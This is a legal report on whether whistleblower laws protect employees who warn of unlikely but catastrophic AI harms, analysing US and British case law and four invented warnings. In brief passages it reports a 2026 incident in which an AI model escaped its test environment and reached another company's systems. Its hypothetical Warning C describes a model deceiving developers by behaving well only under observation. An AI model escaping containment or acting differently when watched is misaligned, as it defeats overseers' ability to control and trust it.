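# Whistleblower Protection for Warnings of Unlikely but Catastrophic AI Harms

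## What a danger-based whistleblower law asks, and four example warnings

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who might act on the report. Whistleblower protection is the branch of employment law that forbids the employer to punish that person by dismissal, demotion, a worse posting or a pay cut, or to threaten any of these. A court applying such a law has to decide whether the employer was required to tolerate the warning, but not whether the warning was right. The law does not oblige anyone to act on the warning.

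The usual argument for these laws is that insiders see things regulators do not, and are less likely to speak up when they could lose their jobs for it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for people drafting such statutes, reports that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits expose 16.5%. But fraud has already happened by the time someone reports it, and an investigator can check. Many warnings about advanced AI are forecasts of disasters that have not happened and probably will not, and the figures give less support to protecting employees who give such warnings.

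Lawyers call a report that earns this protection a protected disclosure. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the main American statute for federal civil servants, an employee who claims retaliation must show that she held a covered position, that she made a protected disclosure, and that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's later action against her (Congressional Research Service, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*, 2024). If she wins, she may get her job back, along with lost pay and legal fees. But according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, most federal laws cover only the employment relationship, so an employer can generally still sue the whistleblower for defamation or open a years-long investigation of her.

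### Reports of violations and reports of dangers

Legislatures have defined protected disclosures in two main ways. Violation-based laws protect only reports of a breach of law. For example, California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects public and private employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. Danger-based laws protect reports of a danger to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

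The federal Act contains both. It protects an employee who discloses information that she reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation" or of certain other wrongs, including "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Congress repeated the phrase about danger in a separate provision for employees of federal contractors and grantees, and Illinois uses nearly the same words in a statute that covers private employers. Railway workers have a differently worded right to report a "hazardous safety or security condition". In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state advisory report about AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) group the federal, Illinois and railway laws together and observe that all of them depend on how serious and how likely the risk is.

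Few states have danger-based whistleblower laws, but at least two do: New York and Illinois. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the only exception to a general pattern of violation-based state law.

### Reasonable belief

An employee often has incomplete information, so these laws do not require her to be right to be protected. Most require a reasonable belief, meaning that a reasonable person with her knowledge could believe what she reported. Under the federal Act, someone who reports a breach of law does not need definitive proof of it, and the breach need not have occurred.

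The usual wording of the test comes from the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999). John White, an education specialist at Nellis Air Force Base, had criticised new Air Force quality standards for the colleges that taught there. He thought they were too burdensome and would reduce the choice of courses. His supervisor, who said he had lost confidence in White's support for the programme, moved him to another post for 120 days. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears such claims, held that White reasonably believed he had exposed gross mismanagement, because he was familiar with the programme and colleagues in similar jobs agreed with him. The appeals court reversed, holding that judges must ask whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew, or could readily have found out, could reasonably conclude that the government's actions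 were evidence of gross mismanagement. Agreement among colleagues may have some relevance but cannot settle the matter. The court also warned that the Act is not "a weapon in arguments over policy", which could make it harder to protect an employee whose complaint is that her employer is taking too large a risk.

The court framed its test for gross mismanagement, and federal regulations now apply it to every kind of wrongdoing the Act lists. The hypothetical observer has the employee's facts and no hindsight, but it is less clear whether the observer also has the employee's training. Ganz and Koch propose a standard based on a reasonable person "with a similar level of expertise". The difference could decide the case for a specialist who reads the logs of a test on an AI model, because a layperson might see nothing in the same logs.

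The Illinois and railway provisions instead use the phrase "good faith", which on its face concerns the employee's honesty more than the quality of her reasons. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, a paper from four advocacy organisations, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) keep the phrase "reasonable belief" for AI workers but want courts to read it broadly, accepting that this will protect some people who turn out to be honestly mistaken.

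The reasonable-belief standard addresses how well founded an employee's belief must be, but not how probable the harm must be to count as a "danger." An employee who reports a bribe is right or wrong about the bribe, but one who reports a danger makes a claim about a probability, and she can be justified in that claim, even certain of it, when the probability is tiny. If she says that a valve has a one-in-fifty chance of bursting this year and it holds, that does not show she was mistaken. Warnings about AI strain the law mostly over how probable the harm must be.

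### Why AI warnings fall outside violation-based laws

Much of the conduct that AI employees fear is lawful at the time. A company may break no rule by training a very capable model or releasing one after thin testing, and Ganz and Koch point out that nobody can report a violation where no law exists to violate. Workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food production have their own federal whistleblower statutes, but technology workers do not. The House fact sheet refers them to general laws on workplace safety and corporate fraud "where appropriate". The workplace-safety statute allows thirty days to file a retaliation claim, compared with three years under the civil servants' Act.

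An employee might argue that her company committed securities fraud by misleading investors when it failed to keep its public promises about safety. But as Wilson and colleagues note, under that argument, staff at a company that never promised anything would have nothing to report, however dangerous its models. Bullock and Arnold raise the same objection to a proposal that would have protected warnings only where the company had breached its own policies, because it would reward companies for having weak policies. Judge-made law in forty-four states restricts dismissals that violate public policy, but it also helps little because, according to Wilson and colleagues, courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation.

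The provision for federal contractors contains the danger wording, so it might cover staff at an AI company that sells to the government, but they would be risking their careers on uncertain protection.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, and they conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Breaking into another company's computers is presumably illegal, but when she gave her warning she could have reported only a risky evaluation, which presumably is legal. California's SB 53 and a proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, both discussed later, are meant to close this gap.

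### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies publicly called for better whistleblower protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

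One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, putting at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection would not solve this because it covers breaches of the law, and no law yet covered much of what worried them.

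They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements against criticism on risk-related matters, and would not withhold vested benefits from critics.
2. Companies would set up a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would let current and former staff raise risk-related concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as trade secrets stayed protected.
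4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Until an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff would keep their freedom to go to the public directly.

The signatories addressed companies, not legislators, and did not say how probable or imminent a harm must be before a warning about it deserves protection. They referred throughout to "risk-related concerns", and the risks they listed ranged from deeper inequality and the spread of false information to autonomous AI systems escaping human control, which they thought could end in human extinction. A company can promise to tolerate concerns of every size, but a statute needs a threshold because it exposes every employer in an industry to lawsuits. The Institute for Law & AI credits the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to persuade lawmakers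 that a statute was necessary.

### Risk in numbers, and four invented warnings

Drawing that line requires some way to compare dangers. The simplest treats a risk as a probability and a severity, and multiplies them:

expected deaths per year = probability of the event in a year × deaths if it happens

The product is an average over many similar cases, so it does not predict what will happen in any one year. Two risks with the same product can also feel and be very different to live with.

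The four warnings below are illustrations. No employee gave them, and the numbers are stipulated, not estimated from any real system.

Warning A comes from an engineer who has studied a model her company has already released. She concludes that it has a 0.5% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The expected toll is 0.005 × 10,000, or 50 deaths a year.

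Warning B concerns a training run, the computation that produces a model, which has not yet begun. The employee has seen plans for a run much larger than any before it. She fears that it may produce a model that escapes control, meaning that it keeps acting in ways its developers can no longer stop. There is no model to examine yet, and she can give reasons for her fear but no figure that anyone could check.

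In warning C the model exists, and an employee's tests suggest that it is deceiving its developers, for instance by behaving well only when it appears to be under observation. That would be a sign of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Her colleagues have looked at the same results and call them an artefact of how she built the test. The dispute is over whether there is any danger, rather than how large it is.

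In Warning D, an employee calculates a 90% chance each year that a widely used chatbot will contribute to forty separate deaths, for example among users who turn to it in a mental-health crisis. For simplicity, we assume there are no deaths in the other 10% of cases. The expected toll is 0.9 × 40, or 36 deaths a year.

A is a worse danger than D by fourteen expected deaths a year, but it will nearly always look like a false alarm. No attack happens in 199 years out of 200, and the chance of at least one over a decade is only about 4.9% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). The engineer who gives warning A will most likely appear wrong for the next ten years, while the employee who gives warning D will most likely have forty deaths to point to within twelve months.

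Whether a legal test protects A, D or both therefore depends on what it measures. A rule that protects only warnings of probable harm covers D but not A. A rule that counts only single disasters above some large size covers A but not D, because D's victims die one at a time. A rule based on expected deaths covers both if the threshold is 30 a year, but only A if it is 40. None of these rules can be applied to B or C without a numerical estimate, which the employees who give those warnings don't have.

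## How courts screen out improbable and distant dangers

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not specify how likely or how soon a harm must be to count as a "substantial and specific danger." Judges have had to address both questions, and later decisions cite the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) on them.

### The Chambers factors

Teresa Chambers was Chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In 2003, after the White House budget office decided not to seek a larger budget for the force, she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. Her supervisor restricted her contact with the press and placed her on leave, and the agency dismissed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board denied her whistleblower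 protection because reasonable people could disagree about police funding. The Federal Circuit held that this test applied only to claims of gross mismanagement and returned the case to the Board with guidance on how to judge a danger.

The guidance consists of three factors: the likelihood that the danger will result in harm, when the harm may occur, and the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences. If harm could come about only under "speculative or improbable conditions", the disclosure "should not enjoy protection". Timing is a matter of degree, so a harm likely in the near future should count toward protection "much more than" one likely only in the distant future. The judges tied likelihood and timing to the statute's requirement that a danger be specific, and consequences to its requirement that the danger be substantial.

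After Chambers, detail alone does not make a danger specific in the legal sense. An AI employee could describe an attack step by step and still lose because the attack is improbable. In everyday English, a danger is specific when someone can say exactly what it is, even if it is unlikely. An astronomer who names the day on which an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth is describing a specific danger in this sense.

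The court's skepticism about remote dangers came partly from an earlier case. According to Government Executive's *Legal Briefs* (1999), Richard Herman, a psychologist at a federal prison camp, accused his agency of not following procedures to protect suicidal inmates. He said his superiors reassigned him in retaliation. The Board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction, ruling that he had made no protected disclosure, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 1999. Nine years later, in Chambers, the court summarized Herman's case as holding that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify.

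The court did not take that sentence literally. Doing so would remove protection from almost every warning, because a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is only potential. The court immediately added that the danger must be substantial and specific, and when it quoted the sentence again in 2017, it made this an explicit condition, saying that such a disclosure is unprotected if the danger is not substantial and specific.

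Chambers's case came back two years later, after the two members of the Board had again rejected her claim, but for different reasons. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit found that one of her statements to the *Post* deserved protection. She had said that traffic accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court called an increase in accidents a serious danger and noted that she had identified both the cause and the consequence. It also found that the danger was certain, "as it had already occurred".

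The court had picked the easiest statement to protect. Chambers had also told the reporter that she no longer had enough officers to protect the city's green spaces, which is closer to a forecast. The two Board members disagreed about whether that remark was protected, and the court found it unnecessary to decide. It denied protection to a budget figure she had disclosed because the figure alone did not show a danger. The court then sent the case back to the Board to decide whether the agency would have dismissed her anyway.

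The 2010 opinion also said that employees who had succeeded in earlier cases had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". Two of these employees were among the people harmed. A Navy employee had complained of toxic residue from missiles that already irritated his skin, eyes and nose, and an Air Force employee had coughed up blood because of the way his agency did sandblasting.

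A third example, a designer of body armour for the Army, is more useful to people who work on AI safeguards. He warned that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the ones his superiors had told him to design against, so soldiers who relied on the armour would be in grave danger. The Board protected him in 1992. Going by the court's summary, it considered how the armour would perform against a mine, not how often soldiers would encounter one. By the same reasoning, an engineer could report that a model's filter against weapons questions fails against tricks users already know, without having to show that a terrorist will probably use one.

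### Whether severity can make up for low probability

The three factors permit two readings, and the choice between them matters more for AI than for parkways.

Because the Act joins "substantial" and "specific" with "and", it can be read to require an employee to meet each requirement separately. If likelihood and timing decide whether a danger is specific, and consequences decide whether it is substantial, then strength on one requirement cannot make up for weakness on the other. A warning that fails on probability would fail whether the disaster would kill ten thousand people or ten million. The Merit Systems Protection Board reasoned roughly this way in the case of an employee named Wadhwa, who had written a letter about patients threatening hospital staff. The administrative judge had found the concerns specific but had not decided whether they were substantial. Citing Chambers, the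 Board held that the prospect of bodily injury was serious enough "to satisfy that prong".

The other reading is that courts should balance the factors. The Federal Circuit called them factors, said that they "guide" the application of the statute, and in 2010 introduced them with "among these", so the list is not exhaustive. Courts commonly let a strong showing on one factor offset a weak showing on another. The sentence about timing is comparative. This kind of weighing seems to suit a danger that is unlikely this year but would be catastrophic if it occurred.

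The wording best fits a mixture of the two. The sentence about improbable conditions makes no exception for large consequences, so there appears to be a floor on probability. Above that floor, a court can weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity. But the judges did not say where the floor is. If "improbable" means less likely than not, an engineer who reports a one-in-three chance that a dam will burst has no protection, and it is hard to believe the court intended this. If it means far-fetched, the floor could be very low.

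The court also applied the word "improbable" to the conditions under which harm would follow, not to the harm itself. Whether a condition is improbable depends on the period considered, and the court did not specify one. For example, if a hospital's backup generator will not start, patients would be harmed only during a power cut, which is improbable on any given night but almost inevitable over twenty years.

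### Two warnings from the same nuclear agency

Julie Johnston and Vaughn Standley both worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons. Each objected to a management plan, saying it would weaken a defence against nuclear disaster. The Board dismissed both claims before deciding their merits. The Federal Circuit revived Johnston's claim and rejected Standley's.

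Johnston was a safety manager in the office that trains armed staff to guard and transport nuclear weapons. In January 2006 her supervisors planned to transfer safety duties from trained managers to other employees. According to Courthouse News, she objected repeatedly that these employees lacked the education and experience for the work, and she says her supervisors reprimanded her for speaking out. An administrative judge found that she had not reported a substantial and specific threat.

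The appeals court reversed on 3 March 2008, eighteen days after its first Chambers decision. Judge Mayer wrote that hardly any activity holds more "potential peril to public safety" than moving nuclear weapons. He added that Johnston had worked for years as a safety expert at the agency, so the government could not defeat her claim at that stage merely by calling it frivolous. Federal Legal Corner's *Whistleblower Jurisdiction Found* quotes the holding, which was only that her allegations were enough to give the Board jurisdiction. The Board then had to reconsider the case on its merits, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

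Standley was an engineer who worked on satellite instruments that detect nuclear explosions. In 2014 he pressed for a third version of one such instrument, SABRS3. His supervisor was considering ending its funding because he did not want the agency to keep paying for it for twenty years. Standley later failed to get a director's post and claimed that his supervisor had blocked him in retaliation. He argued that the government might lose its ability to detect nuclear detonations, and that this was a danger to the public.

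In *Standley v. MSPB* (2017), the Federal Circuit called the disagreement over SABRS3 a policy dispute. Congress had made the Secretary of Defense responsible for maintaining the detection capability but had not prescribed a particular device. An interagency committee had discretion over how to maintain it, and senior policy makers in the Air Force and Strategic Command also opposed funding SABRS3. The Merit Systems Protection Board had accepted that weaker detection could affect public safety. But it found that Standley had alleged neither a quantifiable harm nor a likelihood of harm, and so had not shown "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The court saw no error in that finding.

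Both employees were talking about nuclear weapons, so the size of the possible harm cannot explain the different outcomes. The presence of a numerical estimate cannot explain them either. The 2010 Chambers court attributed Johnston's success to her detailed allegations about the rigours and risks of training, not to any estimate of how often accidents would happen.

A better explanation is the number of further things that had to go wrong. Johnston's office routinely trained with and moved weapons, and one mistake by an unqualified safety officer could hurt someone. The danger Standley described would harm the public only if the government dropped the instrument, the remaining sensors left a gap, somebody set off a nuclear weapon, and the gap made the result worse. If each step had an even chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%, and an even chance is far too high for a nuclear detonation.

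Standley's case is weak authority, though. He had no lawyer, he did not challenge the Board's findings on likelihood, and the court's decision is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels. The judges also said they rejected his danger claim for many of the same reasons as his claim that his supervisor had broken the law, which makes it hard to tell how much the low likelihood mattered.

An AI employee's lawyer would want to argue that her client resembles Johnston. Suppose a company disbands the team that watches for models escaping their test environments, and an employee reports it. The company will say that she, like Standley, has reported a lost detector, and that several unlikely events must follow before anyone is harmed. She can answer that unqualified people are now in charge of a hazardous operation that runs every day. After the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of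 2026, she can also point to a model that escaped, and past events persuaded the court in Chambers.

### The Senate's reactor

In 1978, the Senate's Committee on Governmental Affairs explained that the danger provision would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency was not doing enough for the environment. The Federal Circuit quoted both examples in Chambers.

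The committee did not say how likely the reactor was to fail. An inadequate cooling system can run for years without incident and may do harm only if something else breaks first. If the engineer had to show that an accident was imminent or more likely than not, he would usually lose, even though the committee used his warning as an example of one that should be protected. This is a strong reason to think the minimum probability required under Chambers is low.

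One of the committee's two employees criticises an agency's general effort, while the other makes a more concrete complaint about a defect in a machine. The Merit Board partly kept this distinction in 1997, when it denied protection to a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that had no connection with a particular person, place or thing. On a close reading, the phrase excludes a remote peril only when the employee cannot connect it to anything in particular. The Chambers court quoted the phrase but made likelihood a separate factor, so a warning about a remote peril in a particular reactor might now go unprotected.

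A defender of the court could reply that the example still qualifies under balancing, since a meltdown is grave enough to make up for a modest probability. It also qualifies if likelihood means the chance that the cooling system will fail when the operators need it, which is how the body-armour case was decided. It does not qualify under two separate, strict requirements with a high threshold for probability.

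AI workers can use the committee's contrast as a guide to wording their warnings. "The company is moving too fast" resembles the environmental employee's complaint. "This model gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen in eleven of forty tests, and the release version has the same filter" is close to the reactor engineer's, even though nobody knows how likely a user is to act on the instructions.

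### Warnings A and D under the American test

Warning A concerned the engineer's estimate of a 0.5% annual chance that a released model contributes to an attack killing 10,000 people. Warning D concerned a 90% annual chance of forty separate deaths among a chatbot's users. Suppose both employees work for a federal contractor, where the statute uses the same wording about danger, and a court applies the Chambers factors to their warnings.

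Warning D does well because the harm is likely and near. If some of the deaths have already happened, the employee is in the same position as Chambers was with the parkway accidents. Severity is not an obstacle either, since the court treated a rise in traffic accidents as serious enough, and the Board did the same with threatened injuries to hospital staff. The employee's weak point is causation. Chambers could say that the patrol had fallen from four officers to two, and the employee would need something comparable, such as a change to the chatbot after which the deaths began.

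Whether A's warning is protected depends on the reading. If "substantial" and "specific" are separate hurdles, A's 10,000 deaths easily meet the first but can't make up for a low probability on the second, and a 0.5% chance probably falls short. If courts balance severity against likelihood, A has a good case, since its expected toll is fifty deaths a year against thirty-six for D. A's employee also quantified both the harm and its likelihood, which Standley did not. That answers the Board's complaint in Standley, but the 0.5% figure also lets the company call the danger improbable. An employee who warns of "a serious risk" without giving a number may be safer before a judge who reads Chambers strictly, or may lose as Standley did.

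The timing factor is also a problem for A, because a low annual chance makes the harm seem distant. If the chance stays at 0.5% a year, the cumulative chance of an attack does not pass one half until the 139th year (1 − 0.995¹³⁹ ≈ 0.502). But the model is already in use, and the risk over the next twelve months is as high as over any later twelve. When the risk is constant, the annual probability alone determines the expected date, so a court that counted both low likelihood and a distant date against A would be counting the same 0.5% twice.

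### "Likely" in British law

British law sets something close to a numerical threshold for how likely a danger must be. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects private- and public-sector workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and "tends to show" one of a list of wrongs. The list includes criminal offences, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice and damage to the environment. It also covers cases where someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered".

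The leading interpretation of "likely" comes from *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided on 20 November 2003. Paul Kraus was a human-resources professional whose contract ended after two days. According to Personnel Today's *Tribunal ruling clarifies whistleblowing regulations* (2003), the company said it lacked confidence in his ability to handle the assignment, while Kraus blamed his warning that the employer could breach employment law. The appeal tribunal held that this warning was not enough. Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up* reports that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk, and that the information should tend to show that a breach was more probable than not. The appeal tribunal upheld the decision to strike out the claim without a full hearing.

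In 2007 the Court of Appeal overturned the appeal tribunal's holding in *Kraus* that a worker has no protection if the legal duty he thinks his employer is breaking does not exist. The case concerned a man named Babula, who had reported a lecturer's comments that he believed were a crime. Barnett (2007), in *whistleblowing kraus v penna*, explains that a reasonable belief in the offence was enough, even if the worker was wrong. By Barnett's account, the ruling concerned whether the law had to exist and did not change the appeal tribunal's definition of "likely".

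Under that definition, warning D easily qualifies at 90%. Warning A falls short by a factor of a hundred if the wrong in question is the attack itself. The 2007 ruling does not help the engineer who gives warning A, because it protects workers who are mistaken, and she is right that the attack probably will not happen. A colleague who looked at the same evidence and sincerely but wrongly put the chance at 60% would have a stronger claim, provided a tribunal thought the error reasonable.

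The engineer can distinguish her case from Kraus's by the wording of the danger entry. Kraus had warned about a breach of law, which either happens or does not. The danger entry covers people being "endangered", and a person can be in danger without ever coming to harm. Someone who drives a bus with bad brakes endangers the passengers on every trip, even when nothing goes wrong. On that view, the company has been endangering the public since it released the model, and the engineer can rely on "is being endangered" without needing the word "likely".

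The objection is that this argument covers too much, since every car, medicine and kitchen knife exposes somebody to some risk, and a tribunal would have to decide how large a risk amounts to endangerment. *Kraus* does not help with that, because the employer there had endangered nobody. But the British wording at least lets a tribunal separate the probability of harm from the existence of a danger, which the American factors combine.

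The British government is now reviewing the list. Its consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), was published on 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027. In *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), Littler Mendelson expects a government response during 2027. Ministers want to know whether the existing categories of wrongdoing cover risks from AI, including risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) describes AI and corruption as the two areas that the government thinks it might need to add specifically.

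A new category would help some people, such as an employee who learns that a model could disable part of the power grid with no clear threat to anybody's health. That disclosure may not fit any category on the present list. A new category would do less for warning A, because the law protects disclosures about a listed wrong that has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur. A warning about a future harm in the new category would still have to meet the appeal tribunal's test for "likely", which is more probable than not.

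On the day the consultation opened, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies to "Listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports the remark alongside plans to prepare for loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight. Few scientists who give such warnings would claim that the disaster is more likely than not. Whether the 1996 Act covers them will depend largely on how Parliament drafts the new entry. If the entry lists a harm caused by AI, the worker must show that the harm is likely. If it lists the creation of a serious risk, the company does wrong as soon as it creates the risk, so a worker can report it even while the harm itself remains improbable.

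## Legal tests that accept a lower probability when the harm is greater

In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit left it unclear whether a harm's severity can make up for its low probability. Judges and regulators in other fields have mostly decided that it can, within limits. Their tests, which this report calls severity-weighted, require a lower probability as the possible harm grows. Judges and regulators have applied these tests to leaded petrol, revolutionary speech and company announcements about mergers, and federal agencies use them to decide when a manufacturer must report a hazard.

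### Leaded petrol

The fullest explanation comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Clean Air Act allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Refiners added lead to petrol to make engines more efficient. Car exhausts produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but people also took in lead from food and old paint, and nobody could trace lead in the blood to its source. There was therefore little hard proof that leaded petrol in particular was harming people. In 1973 EPA concluded that the emissions presented "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

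Refiners and makers of lead additives sued, arguing that EPA needed proof of actual harm. Ethyl Corporation added that the harm must at least be probable. A three-judge panel struck down the regulations, but the full court reheard the case and upheld them five to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that no fixed probability makes something a danger. He wrote that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", so EPA could find public health endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or by "a greater risk of a lesser harm". He also noted that a town in the path of a hurricane is in danger even if the storm leaves it unharmed.

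Wright relied on *Reserve Mining*, a decision from the year before about a company that was discharging asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, where several communities got their drinking water. The judges in that case called the idea that swallowing the fibres caused cancer "an acceptable but unproved medical theory" and described the probability of harm as low. They still held that the discharge endangered health, but they gave the company a reasonable time to stop, whereas a stronger risk might have justified an immediate order. Wright concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

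Taken literally, that is a formula:

required probability = fixed level of expected harm ÷ size of the harm

If a court set the fixed level at 36 expected deaths a year, the figure for the chatbot in warning D, a danger that would kill 10,000 people would need an annual probability of at least 0.36%. Warning A would pass, because the engineer puts the chance of such an attack at 0.5%. A danger that would kill a million people would need a probability of at least 0.0036%, and one that would kill a hundred million would need about one in 2.8 million.

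Wright limited this reasoning in a footnote, writing that his proposition "must be confined to reasonable limits". He cited a 1975 case in which the same court had found the worst class of nuclear reactor accident so improbable that the Atomic Energy Commission could give its effects minimal consideration in the environmental impact statement for a new reactor. He added that even a certain harm might be too small to justify government action. The rule therefore requires a minimum probability and a minimum harm, but he did not quantify either. He had no need to, because EPA had found a "significant" risk of lead poisoning, which he considered much more certain than the cancer risk in Lake Superior.

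In a second footnote, Wright answered an objection that AI employees also hear. Ethyl Corporation had argued that plagues and storms differ from lead in the air because people know from experience that plagues and storms kill. Wright replied that nobody had ever released so much lead before, so the lack of a past disaster did not show that the danger was unreal. Congress wanted EPA to act before "any threatened, albeit unprecedented, disaster". An employee who warns of an attack that no AI model has yet contributed to could make the same argument. The argument is weaker for a warning that AI will escape human control. EPA already knew that lead was a poison and that cars emitted it, and was unsure mainly about how much the cars added, whereas experts disagree about whether and how an escape would happen.

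Judge Wilkey, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the majority had let EPA act on hunches. "All true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else," he wrote. He believed that the best evidence of future harm from a substance in use for fifty years was the harm it had already done. This objection has some force against the 0.5% estimate in warning A, because the figure is not based on a record of past attacks. It is weaker against the parts of the estimate that the engineer can measure, such as how often the model gives a would-be attacker correct instructions.

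### Advocating revolution

A generation earlier, Judge Learned Hand had combined probability and severity in a test for restricting speech. The leaders of the American Communist Party had been convicted under the Smith Act of 1940 of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Since 1919 the Supreme Court had allowed punishment for speech that created a "clear and present danger". According to an encyclopedia entry, *Dennis v. United States*, the government had offered no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution. Hand, on the appeals court, upheld the convictions by restating the test. He wrote that courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger.

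In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions, and Chief Justice Vinson's opinion adopted Hand's formula as the rule. Only three other justices joined that opinion, though people often describe the formula as the Court's. Two more voted to affirm for other reasons, two dissented, and one took no part.

Hand's formula weighs the gravity and improbability of a danger against what the government must do to avert it, a comparison the *Chambers* factors lack. Sending people to prison for what they advocate is a severe measure. In a whistleblower case, the comparison would be with whatever the employer and the public lose when the law protects a warning that turns out to be wrong. That loss is usually less serious than a prison sentence, so by Hand's reasoning a smaller or less probable danger should be enough to justify protecting the warning.

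Vinson's use of the formula is a warning, though. He said that an attempt to overthrow the government was a sufficient evil even if it was "doomed from the outset", and he rejected the idea that "success or probability of success is the criterion". Once he had judged the evil grave enough, he hardly discounted it for being improbable. Fornieri, in *Dennis v. United States*, credits the two dissenters, Justices Black and Douglas, with a lasting warning against overreaction in times of panic. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Court adopted a stricter test, under which the government may punish advocacy only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An opponent of severity weighting can fairly say that American courts tried it in speech cases and then returned to requiring likelihood and imminence.

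The comparison with *Dennis* only partly weakens the case for using the formula in a whistleblower law, where it would protect speakers instead of punishing them. A person who dislikes *Dennis* because exaggerated fears put people in prison for their words can consistently want to protect an engineer who warns of a remote danger. But there is still a risk that a grave enough claim will outweigh everything else. An employee could always win by claiming a risk of extinction unless the test also required a minimum probability, like the one Wright described.

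### Merger talks

Investors also have to judge events that may never happen. In September 1976 Combustion Engineering began merger talks with Basic Incorporated. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board approved a sale at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, claiming that the false statements had kept the share price down.

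Securities law forbids companies to make misleading statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider significant. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the company Basic argued that merger talks, which might collapse, were not material until the two companies had agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal. Justice Blackmun's opinion for the Supreme Court rejected that argument and approved an older test for uncertain events, which balances "the indicated probability that the event will occur" with its "anticipated magnitude". Being sold is about the largest event a small company can go through, so investors may care about a sale long before it is likely.

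Blackmun wrote that a court can assess probability by looking at board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between senior people. To assess magnitude, it can look at the size of the two companies and the premium that shareholders might receive. He also wrote that any approach that makes one fact decisive in judging materiality will cover too much or too little. The ruling does not require a company to announce every material fact, because the case concerned only whether what Basic chose to say was accurate and complete.

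The list of evidence would be useful in a retaliation case where nobody has a reliable probability estimate. An engineer might not be able to prove that an attack has a 0.5% annual chance, but she could show that executives had commissioned a study of it, paid for extra filters or briefed the board. Managers who had privately treated the danger as real would have trouble arguing that no reasonable person could believe in it.

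NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* identifies two gaps in the test. The Court never said how large the product of probability and magnitude must be, and jurors who know that an event occurred may overestimate how probable it had seemed beforehand. In merger cases, hindsight therefore tends to help the plaintiff. Hindsight would usually hurt the engineer in warning A, because the attack would almost certainly not have happened by the time of a hearing, and a judge might mistake a year or two without one for evidence that she had exaggerated.

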